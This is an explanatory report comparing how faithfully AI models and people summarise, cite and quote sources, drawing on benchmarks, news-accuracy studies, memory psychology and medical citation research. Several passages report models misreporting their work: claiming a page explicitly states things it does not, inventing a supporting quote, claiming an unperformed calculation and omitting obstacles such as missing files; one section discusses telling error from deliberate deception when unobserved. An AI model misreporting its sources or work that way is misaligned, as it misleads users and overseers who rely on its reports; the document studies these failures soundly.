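Both leaderboards mainly check for statements that the document doesn't support. The second summary of the Port Ellery sentence, which leaves out the shorter shifts, would probably pass because everything in it is in the source. A good score is therefore little evidence that a model keeps important qualifications. These results also date from late 2025, before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

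### Do people write more faithful summaries?

People still had an advantage over the leading models of early 2026. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks, and EU laws in 24 languages.

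The researchers tested 787 potential raters and kept the 167 whose scores were close enough to those of experts. For each of 1,820 documents, three raters scored six summaries from 1 to 5 on several qualities and ranked them overall. The raters did not know that a person had written one of the six.

Human summaries ranked above models' summaries in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on average for faithfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher than people on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points, so a reader who judges summaries by how smoothly they read could prefer the less faithful one.

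These are averages of three raters' impressions, so they don't show how many statements were wrong. Checking a summary of a long novel also takes a lot of reading, so some raters may have missed errors.

Another possible problem is that the human summaries came from existing collections, which the models may have seen in training. Some also weren't written as summaries of the source, such as those for the academic talks, which were the abstracts of the speakers' papers. Liu and colleagues therefore had 81 people write 120 new summaries without AI, with up to two hours for each. The human lead in faithfulness had been 0.29 to 0.38 points, depending on the kind of source. With the new summaries, it grew for all five kinds, to between 0.32 and 0.45 points.

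Model judges also preferred the human summaries. On the research papers, they rated the human summaries more faithful by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and by 0.57 points for the longest third. If this holds for other documents, models fall furthest behind people on the longest ones, where a summary would save the most reading.

Giving the models better instructions and having them revise their drafts narrowed the gap a little. In a smaller test on 120 documents, human summaries won 74% of comparisons on faithfulness when the models had only a one-sentence request, 68% when the models had detailed instructions, and 64% when the models also checked and revised their drafts.

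### Errors in human summaries

Comparisons like these can overstate how faithful people's summaries are if they treat the human summary as correct. Liu and colleagues recount that several earlier studies found models' summaries at least as consistent with the source as human ones, and that Pu, Gao and Wan concluded in 2023 that summarisation research was almost dead.

Liu and colleagues checked the human summaries too. They used four programs that split each summary into single claims and checked whether the source supported each one. The table shows the average scores, which are roughly the share of claims the source supported.

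| Source | Human summaries | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 84% | 78% |
| Research papers | 69% | 74% |
| Sets of news articles | 82% | 75% |
| Academic talks | 80% | 73% |
| EU laws | 85% | 79% |

By this measure, between 15% and 31% of the claims in human summaries had no support in the source. GPT-5.4, which did the checking for all four programs, makes mistakes and must have wrongly flagged some of these claims. But human summaries clearly do contain unsupported claims, and on research papers they had more than the models' summaries did.

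The human summaries of research papers were news articles for general readers, and journalists often add background that the paper leaves out. When the programs could also search the web for evidence, the human score rose to about the same level as for the other sources. Much of what the journalists added was therefore probably accurate, even though the paper didn't support it. Liu and colleagues argue that people usually add such material on purpose to give context, while models more often make it up. The scores fit that explanation, but they can't show why a writer added a claim.

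Human authors can also overstate a finding before anyone summarises it. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier studies which found that scientists and science reporters often exaggerated results. In their own sample, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals had a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 medical ones. Some of those conclusions may be justified, but a faithful summary of one that isn't will repeat the exaggeration.

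## Why do models misreport pages they could open?

Most of the unsupported claims described so far cite pages that open. The model may never have searched, or it may have found a page that lacks the fact it needed. It may also have received an outdated or incomplete copy of the page, or written something different from what the page says. A reader who sees only the answer can rarely tell which of these happened. Researchers have measured some of these causes, but the evidence for others is limited to a few examples and a plausible explanation.

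### Answering without searching

A model that doesn't search has only its memory to draw on, which is often enough for settled facts but not for recent events. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned each day's BBC reporting in six languages into multiple-choice questions for 14 days in February 2026, and put all 2,100 questions to six models. On the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, the models answered 89% to 97% correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it. Random guessing would score 20%. Without search, Grok 4's errors on that service's 25 daily questions rose from about one to twelve.

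It is harder to say how often models skip a search they need. Amani and colleagues found large differences between models in how often they searched, but many of the prompts may not have needed a search. In the news study, Grok 4, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Pro gave no link in 12% to 15% of their answers, although the prompt included an instruction to cite sources. But a missing link doesn't prove that the model relied on memory. Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often but had the third-highest accuracy.

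### Finding the wrong page

With search on, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, but it had also written them. Grok 4 scored 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. There is no human score because the researchers couldn't arrange for people to answer the same questions in time. Three model judges sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause.

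| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| The model used a related page with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave its answer in an unusable form | 137 | 9.2% |
| The model replaced what it had found with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
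| The model misread the right page | 49 | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The model dropped or misapplied a qualification, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

The first two causes are failures of search and account for 71.5% of the errors. The last five account for 289 errors, or 2.3% of all 12,600 answers. In these cases, the model had usually found something useful but still got the answer wrong.

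All three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors. For 141 errors, each judge chose a different cause, so a fixed rule decided. Even if that rule wrongly assigned all 141 to search, search would still account for 62% of the errors. A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o mini made about 43% of the errors, going by the accuracy scores, so the breakdown describes an old, small model more than any of the better ones.

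Errors of the second kind are hard to notice because the answer agrees with a real page. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong". For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a model answered 10% to 12%, the figure in English-language shipping sources. The sources covered different periods and counted different groups, so both figures may be correct.

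All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The gap is also partly due to BBC Hindi covering more local news, which models handle badly in every language. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have led the search engines to favour English pages.

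The news study's results seem to conflict with those of Onweller and colleagues, who found that models nearly always cited pages on the right topic but often made claims that those pages didn't support. It would help explain the difference if pages on the right topic often lack the particular fact, as the page about sailors did. The tasks also differed, and choosing one of five answers about a single detail is much easier than writing a report with dozens of details. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. They didn't sort the extra errors by cause, so models may misreport the right page more often than the table suggests.

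### Searching from a false premise

A search can also go wrong because the user's question contains a mistake. Over four days, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions about real news. One question asked how much of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but that figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform.

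| Model | Flagged the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

On ordinary questions, the same four models scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5 scored 19% on the altered questions, barely better than chance with six options each. It accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

The scoring probably makes some models look worse than they were. An answer apparently counted as correct only if the model chose "insufficient information". A model that pointed out that the organisation was wrong and then chose 53% would have been marked wrong, though its reply might have helped a user more than a refusal. This may be one reason Claude noticed so many false premises but answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

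Suzgun and colleagues think that models accept the user's version of events and then look for pages that fit it. GPT-5's results are consistent with this explanation, but the scores don't record what the model searched for or which pages it ignored. Another model wrote the questions to be misleading, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

### Outdated, false and incomplete pages

A model can report a page accurately and still be wrong because the page is out of date. Copilot's outdated list of NATO members matched the 2023 news story it cited. In the news study, confusion about time caused only 1.8% of errors, but the researchers consider this an undercount. Models also mixed up dates in answers whose errors the judges blamed on the wrong source, for instance by mistaking an article's publication date for the date of the event. Every question stated the current date, which ordinary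 users rarely do, so old pages may cause more errors in everyday use.

False pages are another risk. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Multiple chatbots gave it misinformation, both before and after it published articles about the claims. Publishing a correction online therefore doesn't always stop a model from repeating a falsehood. The chatbots may have relied on false pages or missed the corrections, but it's unclear from the result which happened.

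Publishers also block some AI companies' software from their sites. The BBC asks many AI companies to keep their programs off its site, and they comply to different degrees. Grok 4 cited the BBC for 28.5% of the news questions, GPT-5 for 0.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for none. GPT-5 and Claude still answered 85% and 90% correctly, so other sites must have carried most of the facts. A model that relies on other outlets can repeat their mistakes and miss what they leave out, but the study doesn't show how many errors the blocks caused.

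Errors caused by incomplete pages are harder to study, because neither the answer nor the link shows how much of the page the model received. Anthropic's page reader cuts off long pages, and the models that Fan and colleagues tested couldn't open many of the PDFs they found. A model that receives only the start of a paper may fill in the rest from memory or from what such papers usually contain. That would explain some claims that go beyond the cited page, but there seems to be no estimate of how many.

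### When memory and the page disagree

A model can give a wrong answer even with the right page in its context window. ChatGPT, for example, said that Francis was still pope while linking to a report of his death. The error most likely came from its training data, which would mostly have named Francis as pope, but nobody has confirmed this by looking inside the model.

The 123 cases in which a model replaced what it had found are the best available measure of the problem. Such cases made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other models. Gemini may not have done this most often, though, because it made only about 132 errors in all, and 21.2% of those is about 28 answers out of 2,100. GPT-5 made about 315 errors, so a share of 5.8% to 9.7% would be 18 to 31 answers.

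In some cases, the model's own figure may have been better than the article's. A BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, or about 4,020 kilometres. The usual figure is 4,096 kilometres, which matched a different answer option. The study scored answers against the article, so it marked a model wrong for choosing the usual figure. That answer was accurate, but it would have misinformed someone who wanted to know what the BBC had reported.

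Models may also mix up details from different pages, since they read many more pages than they cite. *From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) refers to a study in which GPT-5 Thinking cited about one address for every five pages it opened. A detail from an uncited page could easily end up beside a link to a different page. This might explain some of the 67 facts that models attached to the wrong person, organisation or place, and it fits the finding by Onweller and colleagues that support fell as models searched more. But neither result shows which page a misplaced detail came from, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

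Models sometimes misreport even a short text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten attempts, and other models gave answers as high as seven. A model receives the word in pieces, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Problems like this probably cause few of the errors about web pages, since the judges found only 49 cases in which a model had misread the right news article.

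### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that training and testing encourage models that can't find a fact to guess instead of saying so.

The researchers start with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

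They prove that a model fitted closely to its training text must make some errors of this kind, even if the text itself contains none. The proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones, in which the model has to tell them apart. It can do so by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Leaving out some correction terms, which are usually small, the result is:

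error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

A model that can't recognise a false birthday will therefore write false birthdays. The researchers derive a rough minimum error rate for such facts from how often each one appears in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

This applies to a model that has had only the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and it would then make no such errors. The second half of the argument is that this doesn't happen because of how most tests are scored. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit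 for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a level of confidence between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model is more confident than *t*. The table shows what happens to a model that is 60% sure.

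| Confidence needed (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula makes it 3.)

The mathematics shows that guessing raises scores under the usual rules, but not how much of any model's behaviour comes from those rules, because companies also train their models in other ways. Search reduces the number of facts a model has to guess, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains whenever a search fails to settle the question. The same incentive might lead a model to write a likely answer and cite the closest page it found, but their paper doesn't test this explanation for bad citations.

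Current models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, is a closed-book test of factual knowledge. The company's "hallucination rate" is based only on the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of correct answers, 79%, and a published net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, 12% of its answers were wrong. That implies a rate of about 57%, since 12 is 57% of the 21 points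 it didn't get.

These rates differ from the share of all answers that are wrong, which was only about 12% for Claude. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Because the test is closed-book, it can't show whether a model that guesses from memory would also guess after a failed search.

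Some leaderboards have started to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) allots this test 15 of the 100 points in the latest version of its overall index, 10 for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. A model that knows half the answers and would guess a fifth of the others correctly gets 10 points if it declines the questions it doesn't know, 5 for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. If it guesses on all of those questions instead, it gets 6 points for accuracy and none for not guessing.

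### Claiming support that isn't there

Models also describe evidence that they don't have. *Is this Citation on Point?* shows this in a test where fourteen model configurations had to decide whether a cited page supported a legal claim. The text of each page was in the prompt, so a failed search or a blocked page can't explain their errors. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that named the wrong case. When a citation named the right case but the wrong page, the models caught the error only 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% of the time in legal briefs.

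The study found that for about two-thirds of the wrong pages GPT-5 accepted, the model wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. For example, one citation was for the principle that courts must read a company's statements in context. GPT-5 was given a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but it wrote that the page explicitly stated the principle and, as proof, quoted a sentence that was not on the page.

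GPT-5 may have been recalling another part of the same opinion, because the correct page was only seven pages earlier. If so, it again relied on memory instead of the page, but the study didn't test that. The reported share of missed errors may be slightly too high, because some of the altered citations may still have been valid. Three legal analysts checked a sample of the citations and agreed with the study's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

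A stricter prompt helped every model catch more of the wrong pages. It told the models to look for any quoted words on the page, and not to write "expressly states" unless the words or a close paraphrase appeared there. GPT-5's detection rate on court opinions rose from 56% to 69%, so it could have checked more carefully than it did under the original prompt. But it also rejected 17% of the valid citations, up from 12%, which suggests that part of the improvement came from rejecting all citations more readily.

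A model can also claim an action that it never performed, as Claude did when it said it had calculated a cosine. Omissions can mislead readers too. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the two new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A model doing research might similarly summarise four out of five reports without mentioning that the fifth never loaded.

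### Error or deception?

A model that falsely claims to have read a page may be making a mistake rather than lying. Research reports often say that their authors read a document in full, so a model that imitates such reports may make the same claim whether or not it is true. It would be deception if the model had registered that the page failed to load and made the claim anyway to make the reader believe otherwise.

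In the Port Ellery example, a log would show that the city council's evaluation returned an error code. This would prove that the model's claim to have read it was false, but not explain why the model made it. A researcher could ask the model whether the page had loaded. If the answer was no, the model had that information available but might not have used it when writing its original report.

Varying the circumstances would help distinguish imitation from deception. If false claims came from imitation alone, they should be about equally common whether or not the model is told that someone will check. If they became more common when the model was told that nobody would see the log, or when reporting a failure would lower its score, deception would be a more likely explanation. Even then, training that rewards confident answers could have taught the model to make such claims in those situations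 without representing them as false.

The strongest evidence that a model misreported a page deliberately would come from its reasoning or its internal workings. If the model wrote in its reasoning that the page had failed to load and then planned to hide this from the user, the misreport would be hard to explain as a mistake. Finding no such note would prove little, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers could also look inside the model for signs that it represented the page as unread while writing that it had read it, as Anthropic's researchers did when they looked for the missing calculation.

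The legal study has no evidence of this kind. GPT-5 improved under the stricter prompt, so it may have been matching topics before without comparing the claim with the words on the page, but a deceptive model might also improve under closer supervision. GPT-5 fabricated explanations by describing text that wasn't on the page, but the results don't show that it intended to deceive.

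## How accurately do people remember and report what they have read or heard?

People also misquote their sources, overstate them and cite them for things they don't contain. How often they do so depends a lot on whether they have the source in front of them. Someone who retells a lecture on the way home relies on memory, and most psychological research on memory for language concerns that situation. Someone writing a medical paper can easily look up most of the cited articles, so poor memory explains an error only if the writer relied on memory. Reporters are often between the two, working from notes that preserve only some of a speaker's words.

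### Wording fades within seconds

In 1967, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs measured how quickly listeners forget the exact wording of what they hear. Her 96 participants listened to 24 recorded passages, each followed by a test sentence that either repeated a sentence from the passage or changed it slightly. They judged whether the sentence was identical or changed, rated their confidence, and said whether any change affected the meaning or only the form.

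Sachs used four kinds of test sentence. Applied to a sentence from the Port Ellery press release, they would look like this:

| Kind of test sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Identical | In July, the authority cut the night fare to one dollar. |
| Switched between active and passive | In July, the night fare was cut to one dollar by the authority. |
| Changed in form in some other way | The authority cut the night fare to one dollar in July. |
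| Changed in meaning | In July, the authority raised the night fare to one dollar. |

Listeners were tested either immediately after the original sentence or after another 80 or 160 syllables of the passage. Eighty syllables is roughly 50 words, or about 20 seconds of speech. In the immediate test, listeners did well on all four kinds of sentence. In the later tests, they were close to guessing on changes of form but still noticed changes of meaning. Sachs concluded that people keep the original wording only until they have understood the sentence, and then store the meaning.

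The participants soon knew what kind of test to expect, which should have helped them pay attention to the wording. Their task was also easier than quoting a speaker from memory, because they only had to compare a complete sentence with what they remembered rather than produce the words themselves.

### Verbatim memory and gist memory

One explanation for this pattern is *fuzzy-trace theory*, developed by the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna. It holds that people store two separate memories of the same experience. *Verbatim memory* records the surface, such as the exact words of a sentence, and *gist memory* records the meaning. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, a paper on false memories, gives the example of a bank robbery, in which the red colour of the robber's jacket is a verbatim detail and the fact that someone robbed a bank is the gist.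 Verbatim memory fades faster, so people rely more on the gist as time passes.

The theory also explains why people can be confident about words they never heard. In a common experiment, participants study a list of 12 to 15 related words, such as "note", "sound", "piano", "sing", "radio" and "band", but not the word that connects them, "music". In a later test, many people say that "music" was on the list. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites a false recognition rate of 81% in one experiment, close to the rate for words that were on the list.

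Many of these people report remembering the moment when the missing word appeared, rather than just finding it familiar. Psychologists call this *phantom recollection*. People report such memories of the missing word about as often as they do for words that did appear (58% of the time in one study).

According to fuzzy-trace theory, "music" seems to have been on the list because it matches the list's gist. It may even seem more familiar than a word that was on the list, because it is related in meaning to more of the other words. People who still remember the exact words should notice that "music" wasn't one of them.

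The same process could mislead someone who quotes from memory. A reader of the Port Ellery press release might later be sure that Ruth Pell had said, "It's too early to tell how much the fare helped," which has nearly the same gist as her real sentence but hardly any of its words. However, researchers designed the word lists to produce errors, so 81% is not an estimate of how often people misremember a quotation.

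Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts that, if verbatim and gist memory both improve with age, the effect of age on false recognition will depend on when children are tested. Soon after learning, older children should make fewer false recognitions than younger ones, because they can still retrieve the actual words. After a delay they should make more, because they remember the gist better. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, describes two studies that found these opposite trends, one with an early test and the other with a delayed test. But the researchers used the timing of the test to infer which kind of memory the children were using, and Schooler points out that measuring it directly would be more convincing.

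### What the theory leaves unexplained

Schooler thinks fuzzy-trace theory explains some memory errors well, such as falsely recognising "music". People who make this error have an accurate but vague memory of the list, which he calls fuzzy rather than false. He thinks the theory is less useful for errors caused by misinformation. In experiments on these errors, people typically witness an event, read a description containing a wrong detail, and later report that detail as something they saw.

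These people have a specific memory of the wrong detail because they did read it. Two specific memories conflict, and the difference between verbatim and gist memory does little to explain which one they recall. Schooler also complains that psychologists keep proposing similar divisions of memory, each preferring their own, without working out how far they overlap.

*How gist and association affect false memory* (2025) describes a rival explanation for the word-list errors, called the *activation/monitoring framework*. In this account, hearing "piano" makes the associated word "music" more active in memory, and each further word on the list adds to the effect. People later try to work out whether they heard "music" or only thought of it, and sometimes get it wrong.

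Testing memory after different delays is one way to compare gist-based and association-based explanations of false memories. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (2021) explains that fuzzy-trace theory predicts people will forget the words on a list faster than the related word missing from it, since gist lasts longer. If memories of both changed in similar ways over time, association would be the better explanation. *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory* (2026) reports that the length of the delay had opposite effects on true and false recognition, which favours the view that the two rely on separate memories. It also notes that the two main explanations don't exclude each other. Under either one, people can feel certain they heard a word that nobody said.

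### How much wording survives

People remember some of the exact wording of what they read. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) asked 41 students to read 32 pages of a popular book on neuroscience and judge how well it taught its subject. None of them expected a memory test. Afterwards they saw pairs of pages that were identical except that one had a minor word replaced with a synonym of the same length, and they had to choose the page they had read.

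Students would have got 50% of the answers right by guessing. The results imply that they got about 60% right immediately after reading and 54% a week later. After a correction for guessing, this means they remembered 20.9% of the tested words at first and 7.3% after a week. The second figure is only just distinguishable from zero.

The students were often wrong even when they felt sure. Immediately after reading, they said they knew the answer for about a quarter of the words, and 78% of those answers were correct. A week later, they claimed to know only 6%, and feeling that they knew an answer was no longer related to whether it was right. When they thought they were guessing, they still remembered about 10% of the words both times.

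Kuhbandner's results are evidence against the claim that people discard a text's wording entirely once they have understood it. But the memory that remains would be little help to someone writing a quotation, because it appeared when students chose between the right word and a single alternative, and they mostly didn't know they had it.

*A test of verbatim memory*, by the linguist Matt Wagers, contrasts Sachs's result with 1978 work by Bates, Masling and Kintsch, which suggests that people remember wording better in more natural settings. This is plausible, because a listener in a conversation may have reasons to care how someone put a point, while Sachs's listeners had no connection with the people on the tape. Kuhbandner also cites a study in which people heard short passages once, without trying to learn them, and reproduced some of the original sentence structure when retelling them.

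People also seem to remember emotional wording better. *Video, text, and memory* (2026) found better verbatim memory for emotional texts, and *Emotional Nuance Enhances Verbatim Retention of Written Materials* (2021) reached a similar conclusion. If this applies to news, a reader of the Port Ellery release might remember the union leader's "our members are exhausted" for longer than Pell's cautious remark about the fare. However, remembering more than Sachs's listeners did falls far short of remembering a whole sentence exactly.

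### Forgetting where something came from

A person can also remember a statement correctly but attribute it to the wrong source, which psychologists call a *source-monitoring error*. For example, a witness who hears a detail from a police officer may later remember seeing it. According to the source-monitoring framework, people usually infer where a memory came from based on its qualities, rather than retrieving a stored label. They tend to conclude that they experienced an event if the memory includes sights and sounds, and that they imagined it if the memory includes traces of their own thinking.

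People are most likely to mistake a suggested detail for part of an event when it fits what they know about the event. *False memories in forensic psychology* (2024) explains that people tend to reject an obviously wrong suggestion because they can't fit it into what they remember.

Someone who reads several articles about the Port Ellery buses might therefore remember a commentator's explanation as Pell's. The mistake would seem right because Pell is more likely than the commentator to have explained the authority's figures. ChatGPT made a similar error when it credited Volodymyr Zelensky with his minister's remark, but a person could have avoided that mistake by rereading the cited page.

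### Press quotations compared with recordings

Adrienne Lehrer, a professor of linguistics at the University of Arizona, compared newspapers' quotations with tape recordings. The Deseret News reported in 1991 that she found 40% of the quotations in national publications' coverage of the 1984 US presidential debates were not verbatim. For Arizona newspaper reporters and the university's professional writers, the figure was 90%.

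The newspaper's report gives three examples of the changes.

| What the speaker said | What the newspaper printed |
|---|---|
| "greenery" | "landscaping" |
| "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" | "The real question is, will we be better off?" |
| "Spanish" | "Mexican" |

The first two keep most of the meaning, as expected from someone who remembers the gist. The third replaces one nationality with another. Lehrer considered most of the misquotations trivial and none deliberate, but the report gives no figure for how many changed the meaning. The 40% therefore measures exactness, not how often readers were misled. A verbatim standard may also count as errors small repairs to speech that many editors would accept, such as leaving out a false start.

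Lehrer blamed memory. People can hold one clause word for word, she said, but they lose its wording as they take in the next. That matches Sachs's results, and it would explain errors by reporters who write down one remark while the speaker is making another. It explains errors in quoting the debates less completely, because the debates were on television. Reporters could presumably have checked a recording, so some of the errors also reflect a decision not to check, or a lack of time.

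GPT-5.4 also altered many of its quotations in the test on parent-teacher interviews, but it had the whole transcript to copy from, so its errors can't be due to fading memory.

### What newspapers' sources say

Most research on newspaper accuracy relies on the people quoted in the articles to identify errors. In 1936, the American researcher Mitchell Charnley sent 1,000 local news articles to the people they cited and asked them to mark any mistakes. They found errors in 46% of the articles. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) used his method on five regional newspapers in each country and compared the results with an earlier survey of 14 American papers.

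| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with a response | 3,287 | 504 | 154 |
| Response rate | 68% | 50% | 15% |
| Articles with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Articles with a subjective error | 47% | 56% | 56% |

Factual errors included wrong names, dates or numbers, inaccurate headlines and misquotations. Subjective errors were statements that the source considered correct but misleading, including those that left out essential information. The Italian results are exploratory because few people replied. If people with a complaint were more likely to answer, the true error rates would be lower than the reported ones.

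Sources said that newspapers had misquoted them in 21% of the American articles and 27% of the Swiss ones. In similar shares of articles, they said their quotations were distorted or out of context. All these rates are shares of articles, so an article with a single misspelled job title counted as having a factual error.

The sources mostly considered the errors minor. On a scale from 1 for a minor error to 7 for a major one, the average for factual errors was 2.8 in the United States and 2.5 in Switzerland. Misquotations were among the most common complaints, but the Swiss sources considered a wrong name much more serious. In both countries, sources most often attributed errors to the reporter not understanding the subject. Hardly any blamed themselves for giving out wrong information.

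In a 2009 Irish study, which Porlezza and colleagues also describe, researchers checked the facts in 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29 of them (54%). The sample is small, but the result is close to what sources reported elsewhere, which suggests that the sources' complaints have some basis.

Reporters, however, reject most of the complaints. Tillinghast (1982), in *Newspaper Errors*, had sources review 270 articles from two newspapers in San Jose, California. The sources reported errors in 47% of the articles. Tillinghast then showed the complaints to the 47 reporters involved, leaving out complaints about headlines, which reporters usually don't write. The reporters disputed 78% of the 200 claims.

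| Kind of error claimed | Claims | Disputed by the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as a wrong number or misspelled name | 84 | 54% |
| Subjective, such as an omission or misquotation | 116 | 95% |

Tillinghast counted misquotations as subjective because, on close examination, the complaints were more often about judgement than fact. The person quoted may feel that the words don't reflect what they meant, even though the reporter wrote them down. Without a recording, neither side can prove its case. The speaker's memory is weak evidence for the exact words, because speakers probably also remember the gist of what they said better than the wording.

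A reporter's denial does not show that the article was right. Reporters aged 36 or older accepted 40% of the complaints about their work, compared with 14% for younger reporters. Tillinghast found no sign that experienced reporters made more errors, so younger ones may have been less willing to admit them. The true number of errors probably lies between the number sources claimed and the number reporters accepted. Reporters accepted about 44 errors, which could affect at most 16% of the articles, not counting headlines.

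### Citations in medical journals

People who write medical papers usually have time to reread their sources, and reviewers and editors read the papers before publication. Even so, the references often fail to support the claims they are cited for. Medical journals call these failures "quotation errors", but most involve no quoted words, so this report uses the term *citation-support errors*.

Researchers usually divide errors in reporting a cited source into major and minor ones. In a major error, the source doesn't support the claim at all. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives the example of a paper that made a claim about lead levels in human blood and cited a study of poisoned rats, even though the study contradicted the claim. In a minor error, the claim is close to the source but not quite right. One paper reported 42 patients when the source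 had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Another wrote that a form of vitamin A in the blood had no association with cancer, although its source had looked only at breast cancer. Language models make the same kind of error when they turn a limited finding into a general one.

Three reviews combine the results of many such checks.

| Review | Studies | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
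| Jergas and Baethge (2015) | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull (2017) | 15 | 14.5% | about 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas (2025) | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% |

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, estimated that an average article with 50 references has about six that are completely wrong. Their total error rate of 25.4% includes some indirect references, such as citing a review article instead of the study that produced the result. Without these, the rate was 21.5%.

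Mogull's figure is lower largely because it measures errors per citation rather than per reference. Most of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references listed at the end of the paper. But authors often cite the same reference several times, and each citation is another chance to make an error. Four studies that counted both found 1,470 citations in the text for 888 references, or about 1.66 per reference. If a paper cites 100 references 166 times and contains 25 errors, its error rate is 25% by reference but 15% by citation. Mogull also left out indirect references wherever the data allowed.

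The per-citation rate better measures how often a reader who checks a claim will find that the source doesn't support it. It is also more comparable to models' support rates.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, used this denominator for a larger collection of studies covering 32,074 citations and found an error rate of 16.9%, with a margin of error from 14.1% to 20.0%. Authors had not improved since the 2015 review, whose data gave a rate of 17.0% when Baethge and Jergas recalculated it in the same way. They also found no trend in citations published between 1984 and 2022, although online journals made sources much easier to check during that time.

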